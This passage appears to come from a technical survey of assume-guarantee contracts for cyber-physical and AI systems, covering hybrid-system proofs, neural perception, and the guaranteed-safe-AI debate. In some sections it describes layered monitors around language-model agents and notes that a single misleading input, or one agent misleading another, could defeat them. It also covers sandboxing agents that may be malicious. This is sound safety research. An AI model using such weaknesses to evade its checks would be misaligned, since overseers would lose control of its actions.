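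We can start from a rough bound and improve it. Suppose both errors are at most 1,000 and the gains are 0.5. The first inequality lowers the bound on e1 to 501, the second then lowers the bound on e2 to 251.5, and the bounds keep falling towards 2. With gains of 1.1, the first inequality gives a bound of 1,101, which is worse than the original 1,000.

This also shows why the errors have to be finite, since otherwise there is no bound to start from. If the errors change continuously, the largest errors up to time t are finite, and one can usually apply the inequalities to them and get the same bound for every t. But a loop can make a value infinite in finite time even if none of its components would do so alone. Saoud and colleagues give the example of a component whose value x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its input, with x² as its output. If the output is fed back as the input,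 x = 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1.

For the vehicle, suppose the error in metres is at most 0.05 times the speed, because reports can be 0.05 seconds old, and the controller keeps the speed in m/s to at most 15 plus 5 times the error. The product of the gains is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the error is at most (0.05 × 15) / (1 − 0.25) = 1 m and the speed is at most 20 m/s. These are the two bounds of the running example, and this proof needs no delay. The original contracts allowed a vehicle at 30 m/s with an error of 1.5 m, because they required nothing once both assumptions had failed. The new inequalities apply however large the error is, and they rule this case out because an error of 1.5 m limits the speed to 22.5 m/s.

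Saoud and colleagues derived a version of the small-gain theorem from their contracts. In the example with gains of 0.5, a component that assumes the other's error is at most 2.2 can guarantee that its own is at most 2.1. The difference of 0.1 provides the margin for strong satisfaction. A gain below 1 always leaves such a margin, and shrinking the margin brings the bound down to 2. They credit earlier work with a similar result for discrete time, but that result required at least one component to meet some contract whatever the others did.

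### Proofs about hybrid systems

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switching, as when a controller decides several times a second whether to brake. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to such systems. As before, feedback requires strong satisfaction.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Its users describe a system as a program that can contain differential equations, and prove that a condition holds after every possible run. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) developed component contracts for it. At first, these contracts could only set fixed ranges for the values that components exchange. They extended the method in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (2018) to contracts that limit how much a value changes between two readings, or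 how fast it changes.

Their main example is a remote-controlled robot that must not drive into a moving obstacle:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | none | each advised speed differs from the last by at most D |
| Obstacle | none | between readings, it moves at most S times the elapsed time |
| Robot | both guarantees above | while moving, it is never at the obstacle's measured position |

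The robot's controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The robot follows the advised speed d only if the obstacle is further away than (d + S) × ε, where S is the obstacle's maximum speed. This is the most the gap can shrink before the controller runs again. Otherwise the robot stops. With an advised speed of 3 m/s, an obstacle that moves at up to 2 m/s and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the gap has to exceed 0.5 m. The model makes the robot's task easier by assuming that it can stop instantly.

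In the composed system, the controllers run one after another. Their order does not matter because they share no variables that they can change. All the continuous motion then runs together for the same length of time, and the components exchange values at the end of the cycle. A component's guarantee in one cycle therefore depends only on inputs from earlier cycles, so the proof can use induction over cycles even though the motion is continuous.

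Users prove each component's contract and show that each output's guarantee implies the assumption of the input it feeds. KeYmaera X then assembles the proof for the whole system automatically and checks every step, so nobody has to trust a new proof rule. The check on connections can fail when measurements are inexact. If each position reading can be off by Λ, the apparent movement between two readings can exceed the real movement by as much as 2Λ. The robot's assumption then no longer follows from the obstacle's guarantee, so the engineer has to relax the assumption and adapt the robot's controller.

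Müller and colleagues compared proofs from components with direct proofs of four systems:

| System | Time, components | Time, whole | Manual steps, components | Manual steps, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 189 s | 1,934 s | 0 | 0 |
| Train control | 873 s | 15,306 s | 0 | 0 |
| Robot moving in a plane | 718 s | 902 s | 31 | 96 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 753 s | 568 s | 50 | 131 |

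Dividing the system into components saved the most time when the prover needed no human help. For cruise control, it made checking about a third slower, partly because contracts add variables, but people had to supply less than half as many proof steps. The four systems have only two or three components each, and information flows through them in only one direction, so they don't test components that rely on each other. Larger systems can be verified if their parts are alike. Bohrer, Luo and colleagues used KeYmaera X to verify speed and acceleration limits for roller coaster tracks with up to 56 components.

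Some systems can't be modeled as components that exchange values only at the end of a cycle. In *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs*, Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) let components send messages while they run, so a contract also includes an assumption about incoming messages and a promise about outgoing ones. They proved that their rules are complete relative to the theory of differential equations, so a proof about parallel components never fails for lack of a rule about parallelism. As with Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, someone still has to find contracts that make the proof work.

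### Splitting a specification across a network

For many temporal specifications, nobody has a general way to build controllers that meet the condition that strong satisfaction imposes on them. In September 2026 Kodai Kanno, Kenta Hoshino and Takeshi Hatanaka published *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, which presents a method that avoids this condition by restricting the assumptions instead. The method works in discrete time over a fixed number of steps, and it covers networks in which each agent has its own requirement and the network's specification is that all of these requirements hold.

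A designer divides the agents into coalitions. Each coalition must be physically connected, and its members plan together. They treat the actions of neighbours outside the coalition as a disturbance, limited only by what they assume about those neighbours. Planning is faster for small coalitions, but they must allow for more disturbance.

The division is correct exactly when two conditions hold:

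1. Each agent's own requirement implies everything that other coalitions assume about it.
2. If we draw an arrow from coalition D to coalition C whenever C assumes something that D is physically able to violate, the arrows form no loop.

If there were a loop, all the coalitions on it could violate their guarantees at once and still satisfy their contracts, because each one's assumption would also have failed, as can happen with the sensor and the controller. Those two could therefore be separate coalitions under this method only if one of them dropped its assumption about the other.

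Merging agents can create a loop of violable assumptions where there was none. Suppose four agents form a ring, agent 2 makes a violable assumption about agent 1, and agent 4 makes one about agent 3. These two assumptions do not form a loop. But if agents 4 and 1 form one coalition and agents 2 and 3 form another, each coalition makes a violable assumption about the other. Any partition can be chosen without checking again for loops if only one agent makes violable assumptions, or if all such assumptions are about a single agent. For a ring in which each agent affects only the next, this restriction is also necessary.

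The three researchers tested the method in a simulation of 12 agents in a ring, each with a pump and two water tanks. Each pump also feeds the next agent's upper tank. Each agent must keep its upper tank within limits for 300 seconds. Its lower tank must reach a set level at some point in the first 200 seconds and stay there for 100 seconds. Some agents have stricter limits than others. Agent 1 assumes that pump 12 stays within two-thirds of its range, and this is the only assumption that can be violated. Without it, agent 1 couldn't meet its requirement when planning alone.

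| Partition | Longest planning time for a coalition | Did every coalition succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | 0.34 s | no |
| 3 coalitions of four | 5.28 s | no |
| 2 coalitions of six | 27.28 s | yes |
| all 12 together | 161.89 s | yes |
| 4 coalitions chosen to suit the requirements | 5.44 s | yes |

In the last partition, every agent whose tanks receive water from outside its coalition has the looser limits, so the coalitions could tolerate the disturbance from their neighbours. Planning took about a thirtieth of the time needed for all 12 agents together.

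## Contracts for learned and AI-written components

The distance sensor in the running example has a contract because its engineers know how it measures distance. Suppose the carmaker replaces it with a camera and a neural network that estimates distances from images. The network's developers trained it on labelled images instead of building it to a specification. It may have millions of parameters, and a small change in the light can alter its output. To prove that its error stays within 1 m, they would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera might take, which nobody has.

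Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still recommend writing contracts for such components. Developers can use a contract to record the sensor quality and surroundings in which they expect the network to work, and the requirements its outputs should then meet. But the contract only documents what they expect, so someone still has to find evidence that the network meets those requirements.

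Components written by language models are ordinary code, so engineers can check them against a contract. But the model works only from the task it receives, which may leave out what neighbouring components assume.

### What TaxiNet has to get right

In 2018 Corina Păsăreanu, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu proposed verifying autonomous systems with deep learning components part by part. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tried this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), on an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along airport taxiways. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a controller steers by these estimates. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

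They first checked that the plane stays within these limits if every estimate is correct, which exposes any errors in the controller. They then assumed the network could give any estimate and computed which estimates it must avoid. To do this, they worked backwards from the states in which the plane has broken a limit, much like the removal of illegal states for interface automata. The result is the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the plane safe.

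In the simplest version of the model, the plane is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and is heading left, straight or right. This gives nine possible estimates but only three commands:

| Network's estimate | Controller's command |
|---|---|
| centre, heading straight; left, heading right; right, heading left | go straight |
| left, heading straight; left, heading left; centre, heading left | turn right |
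| right, heading straight; right, heading right; centre, heading right | turn left |

If the plane is on the right and heading right, only a left turn keeps it safe, so the network must give one of the three estimates in the last row. It may wrongly place the plane in the centre, as long as it correctly estimates that the plane is heading right. If the plane is on the right but heading straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable.

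Developers can test such requirements on individual labelled images. A network that met them on every image would keep the modelled plane within its limits, but tests can only cover some images. Boeing has used the requirements to help specify what the network should do. The method also works for finer divisions of the taxiway. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and plane had 92,709 states, and computing a 301-state assumption took 82 seconds.

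The assumption can also serve as a monitor during operation. The plane's true position isn't available then, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version that refers only to the estimates. With this monitor added, the model checker PRISM confirmed that the modelled plane never breaks a limit. In the simplest version, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the plane can safely reach. Each command has exactly one effect in the model, so the monitor can calculate the plane's position from its starting point and the commands since then. If a real plane skidded, this calculation would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer apply.

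They also calculated the probability that the network violates the assumption, which tends towards 1 as the run gets longer for both versions they tried. The aircraft therefore needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when a violation happens.

### Measured error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. The network recognized a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52% of the time, and it reported right headings as left in 11% of cases. PRISM can use such a table to calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway, however large the network is.

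They then added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of images passed, and on these the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The calculated probability of aborting was very small, but the model treats every new image as an independent draw, which makes the chance of ten consecutive failures roughly 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next one too.

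The calculation also assumes that images in operation resemble the test images, so the problem of shifting inputs described earlier applies here too. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate table for each environmental condition.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Engineers can usually prove some things about a system and test others, but they have to assume the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines all three kinds of evidence into one probability for the whole system. The tool extends Scenic, a language for describing random driving and flying scenarios to a simulator.

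ScenicProver attaches a probability and a confidence level to each contract. A proof in the proof assistant Lean gives a probability of 1. Tests in simulation give a lower bound, and 99.9% confidence means that the testing procedure produces too high a bound at most once in 1,000 uses. The user can also assume a probability, for example based on a manufacturer's specification. When the tool composes two contracts, it adds their failure probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels, which requires the evidence for each contract to be independent.

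One case study is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If both the radar and the laser are accurate, the median is accurate too, because it equals one of their readings or lies between them. Both conditions held in 35% of scenarios, so those needed no tests of distance accuracy. The tool spent all its testing time on the other 65%.

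| | Emergency braking | Drone flying along a wall in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios covered by proofs and assumptions | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, with this evidence | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound after 8 hours, without it | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For braking, 15 minutes of testing with the manufacturers' guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. For the drone, the maximum failure rate fell by half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. This is about the improvement expected from twice as many simulations, which the tool in effect ran by skipping about half of the scenarios.

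Neither study contains a neural network. The simulated camera, for example, reports the true distance plus a small random error. The studies therefore show how to combine evidence about a learned component with other evidence, but they don't show how good that evidence would be for a real network. The results also apply only to the simulator and depend on the manufacturers' guarantees being true.

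Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. The AI coding tool Claude Code took a few minutes to write the proofs for the drone, which was about as complex. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements directly from the contracts, and Lean checks each proof, so a faulty proof can't affect the result.

### Giving a language model the missing contract

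Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, studied what can go wrong when engineers delegate one component to a language model. Their simulated warehouse robot has to drive 12 m across open floor and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, at no more than 0.5 m/s. A worker crosses its route, and the robot must stay at least 0.40 m away. The missing component was the local controller, which sends speed and turning commands to the drive. The other components had these contracts, among other clauses (1 rad/s is about 57 degrees per second):

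| Component | Assumption about the controller | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the person's distance by at most 0.30 m |
| Localization | turns at no more than 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before a stop | the estimated position is within 0.05 m when the robot is at rest |
| Drive | turns at no more than 1.0 rad/s | the robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commands imply between a report and its use |

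They computed the quotient of the system's contract by these three. The result requires the controller to complete the mission and respect all three turning limits.

The quotient sets a condition on the worker's true distance, but the controller receives only reported distances. They therefore replaced this condition with a stricter one on the reported distance, which allows for the errors in the table and for any movement since the report. At full speed, with a report 0.40 seconds old, the reported distance must be at least about 1.6 m. They wrote the stricter condition, called the derived requirement below, in SysML v2.

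A mission-only requirement serves as a comparison. It assumes that all reports are exact and up to date, requires a reported distance of only 0.40 m, and leaves out the turning limits. A third version describes the task in ordinary language, including the other components' error bounds and turning limits.

The language model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Under each version of the task, it first tried to write a whole controller and then a filter for an existing route follower's commands. It had up to six attempts at each, and none passed the tests. It then had to choose from 384 ready-made filters.

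Each filter had to pass 482 simulated scenarios. The other components performed as badly as their contracts allowed in tests of the derived requirement, and perfectly in tests of the mission-only requirement, which assumes they are perfect. Twelve filters met the derived requirement, and all of them kept the whole system safe under the worst performance the other components' contracts allowed. Of the 112 filters that met the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe under those worst-case conditions.

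The derived requirement was also stricter than necessary, since it rejected at least 12 safe filters. In earlier tests on 288 of the filters, the quotient admitted exactly the 24 safe ones, but the stricter version admitted only half of them. When Damera and colleagues allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old, 12 filters were still safe, but the stricter version admitted none. The mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 filters whatever the researchers changed about the other components.

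Given the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12 admitted filters. Given the mission-only requirement, it also chose a safe filter at first, but three of 20 repeat selections were unsafe. The rest of the study used the first of those three. A random choice among the 112 would have been unsafe much more often, so the counts from the menu overstate how often this model would deliver an unsafe design.

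In 30 ordinary runs in a detailed simulator, all the selected filters, including the unsafe one, kept the worker safe. This is weak evidence, because 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The researchers then searched for a difficult setting that was still within every component's contract. There, the unsafe filter came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, and once came within 0.14 m. The filter chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 m away in all four of its runs. A filter that failed as often as the unsafe one would have a 28% chance of passing four runs, so the wide margin is better evidence than the number of runs.

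In another test, a controller broke a neighbouring component's assumption by spinning at 1.2 rad/s before docking. It passed every mission-only test but failed the derived requirement. In all nine runs in the detailed simulator, the spin disrupted the localization, and the robot reported that it had docked when it was still 0.26 m from the dock. The researchers' own controller had also turned too fast, and they corrected it after it failed the derived requirement.

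The model also wrote part of the perception component under a derived requirement. Its code kept the system safe in all 30 runs, after an initial run had revealed a missing scenario in the tests. This is some evidence that the method can also work when a model writes code instead of choosing from a menu.

The study covers one simulated robot and one fairly small language model. Stronger models might have written a working controller. The study also doesn't show that a computed requirement leads to safer choices than a careful description, because the model also chose a safe filter when given the task in ordinary language. If engineers compute the requirement, though, they can't forget an assumption in a neighbouring component's contract, and they can recompute the requirement when that contract changes.

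### Contracts around language-model agents

A language-model agent plans and acts on instructions in ordinary language, which makes its guarantees even harder to state. In May 2026 Bensalem and colleagues proposed surrounding the agent with the three chained layers of checks described earlier. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing residents while they rest. The first layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

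One argument that safe agents must have three layers is that each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. A plan can be compared with the instructions before the robot starts, but the state of the rooms is known only from sensors, and the robot's exact movements only once it moves. This is a good reason to check at three different times, but a weaker reason to have three separate layers, since a single monitor could run throughout and make all the checks. The reply to this objection is that such a monitor would contain the same three layers with hidden boundaries, so nobody could certify each one separately. But if any monitor that makes all three checks counts as having three layers, the claim rules out very few designs.

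The proposal includes no experiments, only illustrative numbers. If the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, adding up the failure probabilities shows that all three succeed with probability at least 0.77. If the earlier layers also remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the second and third probabilities might rise to 0.94 and 0.96. The chain rule then gives a probability of 0.857 that all three succeed.

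Another of the proposal's formulas is wrong. It starts with 0.77, adds 0.02 for each of the three pairs of layers (the probability that both fail together), and presents the total, 0.83, as a lower bound. But if all three layers fail in the same run, the formula subtracts that run three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the run as safe. With the proposal's own figure of 0.004 for such runs, the true probability is 0.826, which is below the claimed bound. The chain rule and the simple sum are still correct.

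Finding the probabilities is harder. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical bounds for independent samples don't apply. If several layers use the same language model, one misleading input could make them all fail. Whenever a developer replaces the model, someone has to measure the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues consider ScenicProver the closest existing blueprint for this work, but its tests rely on independent samples.

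They also want contracts to degrade gradually, so that a small violation of an assumption only slightly weakens the guarantee. This requires measuring how far a behaviour is from the permitted ones. Such measures exist for quantities like time and speed, but not yet for the meaning of a plan. They describe *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, another 2026 proposal, as a first step because it treats minor violations as early signs that an agent's behaviour is drifting.

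The architecture covers only a single agent. When agents work together, one can mislead another with messages that each look harmless, and the first layer checks only a human user's instructions. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to an authorized person, but they haven't yet worked out its contract.

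## World models built from verified submodels

The layers of checks around the care-home robot can stop a harmful action only if their designers know which actions are harmful. In guaranteed safe AI, the approach Dalrymple and colleagues named in 2024, this knowledge comes from the world model and the safety specification, and a verifier has to use both to prove the system safe.

A condition on the system's outputs alone wouldn't be enough to rule out harm. For example, whether opening a valve hurts anyone depends on what is in the pipe and who is standing next to it, so the model has to include both.

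Such a model needs many authors. In the 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme for developing the approach, David Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown that changes electricity demand. Epidemiologists can model the lockdown and engineers can model the grid, but few people could write or check both models. The proof assumes that the world model is accurate, so people have to check it. Reviewers are more likely to be able to check a submodel from their own field than the whole model.

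### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a workflow called a gatekeeper. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. Another AI model searches for a proof that a proposed controller is safe. A small, verified program checks the proof, and people deploy the controller only if the check succeeds.

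In one sample specification, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Most of the statements to prove would be probabilistic contracts of the form "if condition A is true of a subsystem at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range."

The programme had three areas: modelling languages and tools, machine learning, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning area. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the area was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The area's £18 million went to the tools, which would now also cover software and hardware verification.

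ARIA later dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its programme page. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time.

The plans for composing models remained after these changes. Ammann wants a library of results about when models compose, as well as the common foundation for different modelling languages. The programme is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations between them. ARIA wants its theory projects to model a wide range of domains and soundly over-approximate them. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the researchers ARIA has funded, wrote the 2026 paper on assume-guarantee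 reasoning for Lyapunov functions, a standard tool for proving that a system is stable.

Starting with cybersecurity avoids part of the modelling problem, because a program's environment is mostly other programs and hardware that people designed. It also postpones the harder test of proving a controller safe relative to a model of a large physical system. The first-round projects on physical applications are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and similar domains as the tools mature, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

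### Two claims about one sensor

An engineer who proves that the sensor submodel keeps its error within 1 m has proved something about equations. The carmaker also needs to know that the real sensor behaves as the submodel allows. We can write this second claim as a contract too, which we'll call a fidelity contract:

| Claim about | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor submodel | modelled speed within 20 m/s | modelled error within 1 m | proof |
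| Real sensor | real speed within 20 m/s; dry weather | every report is one that the submodel allows | tests and engineering knowledge |

If both claims are true, the real sensor's error stays within 1 m in dry weather at up to 20 m/s. The weather condition comes only from the fidelity contract. The submodel doesn't include rain, so the engineer could have finished the proof without thinking about it.

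As an over-approximation, the submodel can allow every error up to 1 m even if the real error never exceeds 0.3 m.

Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi use "fidelity" in a similar sense in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. An AI agent that books hotels or makes payments through software tools must prove before each action that its records will stay within agreed limits, such as a budget. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world. Their theorem also requires adequacy, meaning that whenever valid records are within the limits, the world is safe in the intended sense. For example, if the records leave out booking fees, they may be valid and within budget while the customer overspends.

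### When the composed model covers the real system

Suppose every submodel has a fidelity contract that its real counterpart meets. The composed model over-approximates the real system under four conditions:

1. Every assumption in a fidelity contract follows from the submodels' proved guarantees or from an assumption about the outside world that is in fact true.
2. The parts affect each other only through variables that the model includes.
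3. A variable that two submodels share refers to the same real quantity in both.
4. Every loop of assumptions contains a delay, and the assumptions in it hold at the start.

For two parts, let R be the set of histories that the real system can produce. For part i, let Ri be the histories that the real part allows when others affect it only through its modelled inputs, Di the assumption of its fidelity contract, and Mi the histories that its submodel allows. The argument is then short:

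```
R ⊆ R1 ∩ R2                    by conditions 2 and 3
R ⊆ D1 ∩ D2                    by conditions 1 and 4
R1 ∩ D1 ⊆ M1, R2 ∩ D2 ⊆ M2     by the fidelity contracts
so R ⊆ M1 ∩ M2
```

The composed model is the set M1 ∩ M2, so it over-approximates the real system. Both safety and liveness properties proved of the model also hold for the real system.

The parts rely on each other in the second line, which needs the same induction as before, now applied to the real sensor and vehicle. As long as both have behaved as their submodels allow, the proofs about the submodels give the bounds that the fidelity contracts assume for the next step. As in Abadi and Lamport's theorem, the assumptions must be safety properties.

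The first condition would fail if the carmaker's assumption about the outside world didn't mention the weather, because the sensor's fidelity contract assumes dry weather. In heavy rain the sensor's reports could then be 5 m off, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle even though every proof about the submodels is correct. This failure is fairly easy to prevent, because the sensor's assumption is written down and a tool can report that nothing discharges it.

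A missing interaction is harder to find. Suppose the sensor and the motor share a battery that the model leaves out, and each passed its tests on a steady laboratory supply. In the vehicle, hard acceleration pulls the battery from 12 volts down to 9, and the sensor repeats its last report. At 15 m/s, a report 0.4 seconds old can be off by 6 m, even though the speed is well within the limit. No tool can detect this from the contracts, because none of them includes voltage. Once someone notices the problem, the repair is routine. Voltage becomes a variable, the sensor assumes at least 11 volts, and a submodel of the battery guarantees this as long as the motor's current stays below some limit.

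Ciliberto and colleagues state a similar condition for combining software modules. During any joint operation, each module may change only in ways its own description allows, even while it waits. For example, a merchant might charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for charges even when the agent isn't using it. Two modules can therefore interfere even if they share no variables. If the condition holds, the evidence for each module carries over to the combination, without a new proof for every pair.

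The agent also runs in a sandbox, where it can affect the world only through the modelled tools. This removes one source of unmodelled interaction, so the evidence about the tools applies to any agent, even a malicious one. That evidence still depends on the bank and the hotel behaving as their modules describe.

Two submodels can also use one name for different quantities. Suppose the controller calculates speed from wheel rotation, while the sensor's error depends on speed over the ground. The two speeds normally agree, but if the wheels lock on an icy slope, the wheel speed is zero while the vehicle may be sliding at 25 m/s. The controller has kept "speed" within 20 m/s, yet the sensor's assumption about "speed" is false. A name can also be unclear about time. "Booked" may mean that a hotel once confirmed a room or that it is still holding one, and after a cancellation, only the first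 is true. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every interface define the units, coordinate system and time span of its values as well as their format.

The condition on loops matters especially when a system restarts. Suppose a model of a power grid is accurate as long as demand stays within the forecast, and a model of demand is accurate as long as the grid's voltage is normal. When power returns after a blackout, heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once, so demand is above the forecast and the voltage is low. Both assumptions are false, so neither fidelity contract is broken, but the composed model may not contain anything like this history. Adding a delay to the contracts wouldn't help, because the bounds fail at the first step, so the engineers need a separate model for restarts.

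### Evidence for assumptions about the world

A proof can't establish that the real sensor stays within its submodel or that the assumption about the outside world is true, but engineers can support these claims with measurements. If 3,000 test drives produce no sensor report outside the submodel, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 drive in 1,000 would produce one. This conclusion is valid only if the test drives are independent and later drives resemble them. Testing the sensor alone wouldn't reveal the problem with the shared battery.

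Another way is to make the submodel more cautious, for example by allowing errors of up to 3 m. The real sensor is then more likely to stay within the submodel's bound. But the controller's contract assumes errors of up to 1 m, so its engineers need a new proof and perhaps a slower controller. In a feedback loop, a looser bound on one quantity can also loosen the bounds on others.

How much caution is necessary depends on how the outside world can change. Ciliberto and colleagues list several cases, including these:

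| Outside change | What the submodel must allow | How the agent can stay within its limits |
|---|---|---|
| other account holders withdraw money up to an agreed limit | every withdrawal up to that limit | keep enough in reserve |
| a metered service adds charges at a limited rate | the highest rate for the whole duration | stop before the reserve runs out |
| a hotel holds a room until a set time | no change before that time | finish, renew or release the booking in time |
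| an airline may cancel a flight | both outcomes | have an acceptable way to continue after either |

A bound on the rate of change helps only if the waiting time is limited too. If the agent might have to wait indefinitely, the submodel may have to allow for so much change that the agent can't prove any useful action safe.

Engineers can also monitor assumptions while the system runs. Ammann wants tools that compare incoming observations with the world model and report discrepancies. The 2024 thesis describes a stricter arrangement, in which a verifier must confirm before every action that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, so by induction the system can always be brought to safety.

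This induction also depends on the model. If the model overstates how well the brakes work, the backup's proof contains the same mistake. A backup is therefore most useful if it depends on fewer assumptions than the main controller. A monitor is limited by what it can observe and how fast it reacts. A vehicle that doesn't measure its battery voltage can't detect the drop directly, and at 20 m/s it travels 10 m in the half second it might take to notice bad reports.

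### The dispute over the model-to-world gap

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think most of the difficulty lies in this step from the model to the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong.

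Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposed world models with the ones structural engineers use to calculate forces in buildings and bridges. Critics doubt that comparable models are possible for biology or human behaviour, because nobody has a complete set of rules for either, and a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that any specification of an outside concept such as harm is bound to be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits instead.

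A calculation illustrates the critics' case. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 if the model holds, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the real situation falls outside the model. The total probability of harm is then at most 0.0101. About 99% of that bound comes from the chance that the model doesn't apply, so improving the proof would hardly lower it.

Proponents reply that they never promised certainty. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the programme at ARIA, points out in a reply to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, and that a specification can limit the probability of harm. Others add that a guarantee doesn't require a perfectly accurate model, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that a monitor can switch the AI system to a safe mode when the model seems wrong. These are good answers to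 the charge of promising certainty, but only the monitor can reduce the 1 in 100 in the example, and only when it catches the mismatch in time.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the position paper, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds at length. According to the post, the approach is for AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another comment dismisses useful over-approximations as infeasible and argues that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

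The point about monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. The question about psychology is much harder to answer. A sound model of someone who reads an AI system's messages would have to allow almost any reaction, so hardly anything useful would follow from it. Designers can partly avoid this problem by restricting the system to tasks such as choosing settings for a power grid, but many valuable uses of AI involve talking to people.

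Dalrymple concedes some of this in the 2024 thesis's criteria for early applications. They favor areas where scientists already broadly agree on how things work, measurements are not too difficult, and small initial differences don't swamp the predictions. Ammann also agrees with the critics about where the risk lies, writing that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. But Ammann and the critics disagree about whether a proof is still worth having.

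Submodels make the gap easier to examine because different specialists can test separate fidelity contracts, rather than a single claim that the model fits the world. But dividing the model also creates the second and third conditions above, about interactions and the meaning of variables, and no test of a single part can establish either.

### World models that a system learns

So far, people have written the submodels, perhaps with an AI model's help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an AI agent instead learn its world model from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse. Delgrange describes this simplified model as a contract with the real environment, which the agent must maintain by continually estimating how far the model's predictions can be trusted in each region.

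In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. Its model predicts that a shortcut the robot has rarely visited is fast and safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the robot has never seen one there. A proof based on the model would be worthless for the shortcut, so the verifier should mark it as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

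Delgrange wants to build on an existing method that keeps every model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them. This gives the agent a cautious bound derived from measurements, but such methods need a lot of data and don't yet scale to large problems.

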